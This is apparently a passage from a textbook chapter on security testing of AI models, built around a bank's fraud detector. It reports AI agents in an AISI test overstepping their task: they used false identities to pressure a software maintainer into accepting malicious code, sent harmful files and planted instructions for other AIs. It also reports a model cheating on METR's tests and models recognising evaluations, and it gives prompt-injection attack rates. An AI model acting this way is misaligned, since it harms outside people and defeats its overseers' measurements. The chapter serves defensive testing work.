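This makes developers' figures hard to compare. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, its links to outside services. Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker hijacked its browser agent 31.5% of the time when the agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards. VentureBeat points out that these numbers should not be compared directly, because the tests used different attacks and targeted different parts of the system.

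Safeguards around the model also affect how often attacks succeed. In Anthropic's browser test, Opus 5 with extended thinking had an attack success rate of 3.70% without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the rate was zero across 129 scenarios inside Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the 3/n rule would only support a rate below about 2.3%. A bank that puts the same model in its own software would have to repeat the test, because it would not have the same safeguards.

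Attacks can also be spread over several messages in a conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives results for 15 models. Against GPT-5.4, 2.7% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 24.7% of multi-turn attacks. Amazon's Nova Micro was more vulnerable to single-message attacks, with 64.9% succeeding, compared with 30.9% of multi-turn attacks. A tester can't infer one rate from the other, so an agent that holds conversations needs both tests.

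### Repeated attempts

As with random tries at the fraud detector, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the success rate per attempt. Real results for agents are usually lower than this formula predicts. The table compares the formula with published figures for several versions of Anthropic's Claude. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures, for a graphical-interface agent without safeguards, come from VentureBeat. The figures in the last two rows are quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The tests differ, so the rows don't show how much the models have improved.

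| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within k attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Attempts on the same target are not independent because some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose an attack works half the time on 10% of the bank's tasks and never on the rest. Its success rate per attempt is 5%, so the formula gives a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts, but the true chance for a randomly chosen task is 10%. If attackers learn from each failure, the formula can instead underestimate their chance of success, because their later attempts are better than their first.

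The tester should therefore directly measure how often at least one of k attempts succeeds, where k is the number of attempts an attacker could make before somebody notices. In the test that Schneier quotes, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5.

Confidence intervals also need to account for attempts being grouped by scenario. In the competition, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. Treating those attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 0.6%. But attackers broke 13 of the 37 scenarios at least once, and the interval for that share runs from about 22% to 51%, even if the scenarios are a random sample of possible tasks. The second interval better reflects the uncertainty about a new scenario when only 37 have been tested. To compute an interval for a rate over k attempts,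 the tester can resample whole scenarios, keeping all the attempts on each one together.

Random variation also affects tests of whether a repair worked. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had succeeded did not always work again on the same model. If an attack works half the time, one failed replay is very weak evidence of a successful repair, but five failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time if the repair had no effect.

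### Keeping the test contained

Testing an agent can harm people outside the test because the agent has real abilities. This happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve security challenges on two simulated networks.

AISI ran the agents in virtual machines that separated them from its other systems. It gave them open internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

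The worst of these actions came from an agent that tried to get malicious code accepted into a piece of open-source software. It created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to pick up. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said several cases came close to causing it.

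These actions began on 25 July. AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI had not been monitoring the evaluation itself.

The counts imply that 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21%, contained an unsanctioned action. That is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and messages on the public internet, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions were also part of one sustained effort by one agent.

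The agents were trying to complete their task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive people or use the internet in this way. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, and none needed to, because they could already reach the internet from inside it.

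AISI drew several lessons for containing a test:

- Somebody has to justify internet access for each test, and network controls should limit it.
- Monitoring should follow the run as it happens and be able to block an action.
- Testers should assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and limit in advance what it could reach.
- Testers should check that each task has a solution by the intended route.

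The bank could apply these lessons by testing its agent with invented customers, an email server that accepts messages but delivers none, and no passwords that work on real systems. Before the first run, the tester should send a harmless request from inside the test environment to an outside address. The request should fail and set off an alarm.

### Models that cheat on tests or recognise them

Containment also helps keep test scores valid, because an agent that can reach the answers may use them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model often exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost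 entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Its standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, is sensible for measuring ability, but a security tester should also record each case as a failure to stay within scope. If the bank's agent edited the log that the test oracle reads, it could appear to pass every test. The tester should keep the oracle and its records where the agent can't reach them, choose the rule for cheating before testing, and publish how often it applied.

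A model may also recognise that it is in a test, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Such recognition can bias the result in either direction. An agent that behaves better under observation will look safer than it is, while one that treats its surroundings as fictional may look worse because it does things it would not do to real people. AISI could not establish to what extent its agents had believed the internet was part of the exercise.

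Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and testers can search that text for signs that the model recognized the test. Suppose the bank's agent mentions a test in 300 of 1,000 runs and never breaks a rule in those, but breaks a rule in 14 of the other 700. It breaks a rule in 1.4% of all runs and in 2% of the runs without a mention. The 2% figure is probably the better guide to real use, although the two groups of runs may differ in other ways.

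However, reading a model's reasoning is not enough to tell whether it suspects a test. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 voiced suspicion of being tested less often than several earlier models did, but the company doesn't know why. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity in a case where Opus 5 had used a forbidden command to fetch a web page. The activity suggested that the model was considering how a grader would see the action, although this was not a training exercise. A bank with only query access can't examine internal activity, but it can make its simulated records harder to tell from real ones and compare the agent's rule-breaking in tests with the rule-breaking that monitoring finds in daily use.

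## Judging the results and deciding when to stop

In one of the agent tests, changing the test oracle halved a model's score for completed tasks. The choice of oracle matters for a fraud detector too, because nobody knows the right answer for many of the payments a tester invents.

### Oracles without a known answer

For a known fraud, the test oracle (the rule for judging whether an output is correct) is simple. The detector should still flag the fraud after any change the thief can make. For other payments, ETSI's *Security Testing of AI* (2024) describes several substitutes for this oracle.

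A statistical oracle compares a large set of answers with what the tester expects. Suppose the detector normally flags 60 payments in 10,000. The count would usually vary by chance between about 45 and 75, so a count of 95 suggests that something has gone wrong. The oracle gives a probability instead of a definite verdict, and it doesn't identify the wrong answers. It also misses errors that cancel out. For example, if an update makes the detector miss 5 more frauds and flag 5 more honest payments, the count is still 60.

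In differential testing, the tester sends each payment to the detector and to a reference model, and treats any disagreement as a possible fault. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied this to neural networks, using gradients to search for inputs on which similar networks disagree. The tester still has to work out which model is wrong, and the method misses faults that both models share. In the earlier example of two detectors, 20 of 100 changed frauds fooled each detector and 18 fooled both. Comparing their answers would reveal only 2 of the first detector's 20 misses. If the detectors failed independently, it would reveal about 16. A reference model that another supplier trained on different data is therefore more useful than a retrained copy.

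Metamorphic testing checks a relation that should hold between a program's answers to related inputs. For example, sin x should equal sin(x + 2π), so a tester can check a sine program without knowing either value. The fraud detector should give the same answer when a customer enters the same value in another currency, so the tester sends a payment in euros and its equivalent in yen. If the scaling software turns 0.8 into 0.08, as in the earlier example, the detector may flag one payment and pass the other, which exposes the error.

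A relation can hold even when both answers are wrong. For example, a detector that passes every payment satisfies the currency relation. The relation itself can also be false. If thieves favour a certain currency and the detector uses currency as an input, different answers may be correct, so someone who knows the bank's payments should approve each relation before the test.

Testers can recognize some faults without comparing the output to anything. For example, a numerical error can make a network return "not a number" (NaN), which is a failure whatever the right answer was. In most programming languages, the test "NaN is above zero" is false, so a system that flags payments with positive scores would let the payment through.

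### Coverage of trees and ensembles

Coverage measures how much of a model the tests have exercised. For a decision tree, it can be the share of leaves that at least one test reaches. Only one path leads to each leaf, so covering every leaf also covers every path. The tester can read from the tree which ranges of feature values lead to each leaf and construct an input within them.

Full leaf coverage is weak evidence of robustness. For example, the tree that flags payments with an amount above 0.6 and an age below 0.4 has three leaves. The payments (0.3, 0.5), (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.3) reach all of them, and the tree may classify all three payments correctly, but the thief can still get the last one through by raising the age by 0.1. Leaf coverage is more useful for finding untested parts of the tree, such as a narrow leaf that an attacker could have planted as a backdoor.

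For an ensemble, the tester should count combinations of leaves, one from each tree. The three voting trees in the earlier example have six reachable combinations. The payments (0.6, 0.3) and (0.95, 0.6) together reach every leaf of every tree, but only two of the six combinations. The ensemble gives the same answer to every input within a combination, so testing one input from each reachable combination would show its answer to every possible payment. A large ensemble usually has too many reachable combinations to count, in which case the tester can report how many the tests reached but not what share.

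### Coverage of neural networks

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = number of neurons that exceed t at least once / number of neurons

ETSI's printed coverage formula counts a neuron only if every test input activates it, so adding tests can never raise the coverage.

In the small example network, the thief's payment of (0.8, 0.3) gives neuron outputs of 0.5 and 0.1. Both exceed a threshold of 0, so this one payment achieves 100% coverage, yet a change of 0.16 gets it past the network. Larger networks can be almost as easy to cover. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved close to 100% coverage.

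Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured the coverage of the original test images on eight networks. It averaged 86% with a threshold of 0 and 1% with 0.75.

Other measures use the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training. K-multisection coverage splits each range into k equal parts and counts the parts that the tests reach. Neuron boundary coverage is the share of all regions outside these ranges that at least one test reaches. Each neuron has two such regions, one above its range and one below.

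Surprise adequacy measures how unusual an input is to the network, compared with the training data. The distance-based version uses the list of neuron outputs for each input:

surprise = distance to the nearest training input with the same answer / distance from that training input to the nearest one with a different answer

The thief's payment has the outputs (0.5, 0.1). Suppose the nearest training payment that the network flags has the outputs (0.5, 0.2), and the unflagged training payment nearest to that one has (0.1, 0.2). The first distance is 0.1 and the second is 0.4, so the surprise is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or 0.25. To turn surprise into a coverage measure, the tester chooses a lower and an upper limit, divides the range between them into equal parts and counts how many parts contain the surprise value of at least one test.

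### Evidence on neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* presented neuron coverage as a better measure than code coverage, which is easy to improve on because a network runs much the same code for every input. Later researchers asked whether neuron coverage is related to robustness.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each on three sets of adversarial examples, for a total of 100 networks. They compared coverage with the CLEVER score, an estimate of the robustness radius that doesn't rely on a particular attack. The score's correlation with neuron coverage was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. Retraining that raised coverage did not reliably raise robustness. Some results differed between types of network.

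This is good evidence that a buyer can't use coverage to pick a robust network. It is less direct evidence about test sets, because Dong and colleagues compared different networks on the same images. Harel-Canada and colleagues varied the tests instead, modifying PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack to raise neuron coverage as well as fool the network. They made 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. Of 64 correlations between coverage and attack success, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. As they gave coverage more weight, average attack success fell from 65% to 35%. Some fall was likely because the search now had two aims, but the result still means that trying to raise coverage can make a test weaker. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal, though they don't call it useless.

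*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the early coverage-guided tools found so many failures because they searched for adversarial examples, not because they reached high coverage. A replication supports this. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, had found a coverage-guided tool less effective than PGD. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed that result on four datasets and nine networks. They also retrained networks on tests that had raised coverage and on tests that had not, and found no significant difference in quality.

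Yang and colleagues found that retraining on gradient attacks did not fix the failures found by the coverage-guided tool, even when they limited the tool to the same kind of pixel changes. So the tool seems to find some failures that gradient attacks don't, which is a reason to run both.

Newer coverage measures have their own problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a 2023 measure based on how widely neuron outputs vary. If a neuron outputs 10 on one test and −10 on another, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests more. The measure's designers dealt with this by ignoring tests that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42% in the experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester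 can't use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues also argue that low fault-finding does not by itself make a coverage measure bad, because a test set that contains only attacks may find many faults and still leave most ordinary behaviour untested. This is fair for general quality testing, but a security tester is mainly looking for faults.

The latest results suggest that the choice of measure has little effect on how much retraining helps. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) used seven measures to guide searches for images that networks misclassify after changes such as fog or blur. Retraining on these images raised accuracy on unseen altered images by an average of 78 percentage points, and the gains were broadly similar for every measure. The fastest measure took about two hours on average and the slowest more than two days, so a fast measure is the better choice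 for this kind of search. These results do not cover an attacker who looks for the worst possible change.

Testers can also choose inputs without looking at the network's internals. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) found that diversity among the test images was a better guide to finding faults than coverage, and that the best diversity measure took less time to compute.

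### When to stop

The tester has the clearest reason to stop once every test input has either a proof of robustness or a successful attack, because more searching can't change the result. The tester can often stop sooner. For example, if the bank requires robust accuracy of at least 95% on 1,000 known frauds, 950 proofs are enough to pass the detector, and 51 successful attacks are enough to fail it.

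A tester who wants a statistical bound on the failure rate should fix the number of tests in advance. By the earlier calculation, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% requires 3,000 independent payments without a failure. A tester who sees a failure and keeps adding payments until the bound looks acceptable can no longer claim 95% confidence, because the detector has had several chances to pass.

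When the tester has only attacks, the usual rule is to make them stronger until the result stops changing. These invented figures show the pattern for PGD on 1,000 frauds:

| Steps | Random starting points | Frauds still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 912 |
| 100 | 1 | 874 |
| 100 | 5 | 851 |
| 500 | 5 | 848 |
| 500 | 20 | 848 |

The tester can stop here and report robust accuracy of at most 84.8%. Stopping after the first row would have overstated it by more than six points. But the figures can also level off because the attack is stuck, so the tester should first try a different kind of attack on the remaining 848 frauds. For black-box attacks, testers count queries instead of steps. If a thief could send at most 200 payments, the tester can stop at 200 queries even if the success rate is still rising.

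ETSI's stopping criteria rely on measures of robustness, such as the Lipschitz constant, rather than on this rule. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the score can change. In the example network, changing both inputs by up to ε changes the score by at most 4ε. The thief's payment scores 0.6, so he needs a change of at least 0.6 / 4 = 0.15, which is the true radius.

For large networks, testers usually multiply the layers' constants together, which can give a much too cautious result. Here the constants are 2 and 3, so their product is 6 and the guarantee is only 0.6 / 6 = 0.1. The CLEVER score, another of ETSI's measures, estimates the limit from samples, so it provides no guarantee.

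### Signs of a weak test

Besides the signs of gradient masking, such as an attack that fails even with no limit on the change, several results should make a tester distrust a test of any algorithm family:

- Robust accuracy is higher than ordinary accuracy. The tester has probably left out some inputs.
- An attack succeeds on an input that a verifier has marked as safe. One of the programs has a bug, or they use different perturbation sets or rounding.
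- The attack finds nothing in a model that the tester has deliberately weakened.
- The result changes greatly with a new random seed.
- Most of the failed attacks returned the original input or produced a payment that could not exist.

The check with a weakened model is especially useful because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. The tester can also run the attack on a linear model and compare the size of the changes it finds with the exact radius.

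### Comparing models from different families

Suppose the bank is choosing between a single tree, boosted trees and a neural network. It should train all three on the same data and test them on the same frauds with the same perturbation set. It should also set each detector's threshold so that all three block the same share of honest payments, such as 1 in 200. Otherwise a detector could look more robust simply because it flags more payments.

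The attacks should not be the same. PGD does nothing to a tree, so using it on all three would favour the tree models. Each candidate needs the strongest method that suits it, and the results may then look like this:

| Candidate | Method | Robust accuracy on known frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Exact calculation | 84% |
| Boosted trees | Verifier with a time limit, then attacks | 86% to 89% |
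| Neural network | Verifier with a time limit, then attacks | 71% to 91% |

On these invented figures, the boosted trees are more robust than the single tree on this test set, because even their lower bound is higher. The network could be the best or the worst of the three. A bank that compared only attack results would choose the network for its 91%, and one that compared only proofs would reject it for its 71%.

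Small differences may also be due to chance. Suppose one detector withstands every attack on 850 of 1,000 frauds and another does so on 830. The tester should look at the frauds on which they differ. If only the first withstands every attack on 60 frauds and only the second does so on 40, the difference is 20, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40) = 10. A gap of two standard errors is only moderate evidence that the first is better.

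Published figures rarely allow a comparison like this. Researchers mostly test each family on data it handles well, which means tables for trees and photographs for networks. Most attack tools were also first developed for photographs. The breast-cancer tree from earlier has an average radius of 0.173, while researchers test the leading photograph classifiers with changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. These figures don't show that the tree is five times as robust, because they come from different tasks with different numbers of inputs, and the first is an average radius while the second is a limit that the testers chose. Studies that test several families on the same records, such as the CARE experiments on network intrusions, are a better guide, but the bank still needs to test the candidates on its own payments.

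### The test report

A test report should let another tester repeat the work and let the bank see what the result depends on. It should contain:

- the exact model, with its file hash, threshold and surrounding software
- the source, date and size of the test data, and how the tester chose it
- the assumed attacker, including access, number of attempts and perturbation set
- the properties tested, their measures and the pass marks set before testing
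- the oracle for each test, and any cases it could not decide
- the tools and their versions, settings, random seeds and time limits
- the results, including unresolved cases and the checks for a weak test
- anything left out, and the reason

The bank might state the main result like this: "Of 1,000 known frauds, the verifier proved 812 safe, 96 got through and 92 remain unresolved. Robust accuracy is between 81.2% and 90.4%. The pass mark was 95%, so the detector fails." If 30 of the 96 got through unchanged, the bank should report that too, because improving ordinary accuracy might fix those.

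The tester should keep the successful attacks so that the bank can rerun them after a repair. A thief could also use them, so the tester should store them in a separate file that few people can open.

### Retesting after a change

Some changes invalidate nearly every result, while others affect only a few.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retraining | All tests of the model, including accuracy, attacks, proofs, backdoors and confidentiality, plus integrity checks on the new data |
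| Drift in payments | Accuracy, reliability and robust accuracy on recent payments, after checking that the perturbation set and pass marks still fit |
| New threshold | Accuracy, blocked honest payments, attacks and proofs |
| New member of an ensemble | All tests of the complete ensemble, plus the new member's own tests |
| New scaling software or number format | Metamorphic tests, load tests, and attacks and proofs on the complete system |
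| New limit on attempts, or a new kind of thief | Tests that assumed the old limit or the old attacker |

Drift invalidates the percentages, since this year's frauds may not resemble last year's, but a proof about an individual payment still holds because the model has not changed.

Changing the threshold can greatly affect the results. Suppose the bank raises the threshold of the linear detector with weights of 3 and −2 from 0 to 0.5, to block fewer honest customers. The radius of the thief's payment falls from 0.26 to 0.16. Frauds that score between 0.5 and 1 were safe against changes of 0.1, but the thief can now get them through with changes of that size. The tester can recalculate all this from saved scores for a linear model, but has to repeat the attacks or proofs for a network.

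After retraining, the old attacks are worth replaying first because this is quick and may reveal a failure at once. Inputs that nearly fooled the old model are also worth keeping. Kim and colleagues made 101 deliberately faulty versions of an image classifier. The ordinary test images detected 44 of them. When an attack altered those images, but not enough to change the original model's answers, the altered images detected 46. The difference is too small to prove much, but near misses are easy to save. If the new model passes all the old tests, the tester still has to run new attacks against it, as with the repaired Go programs.
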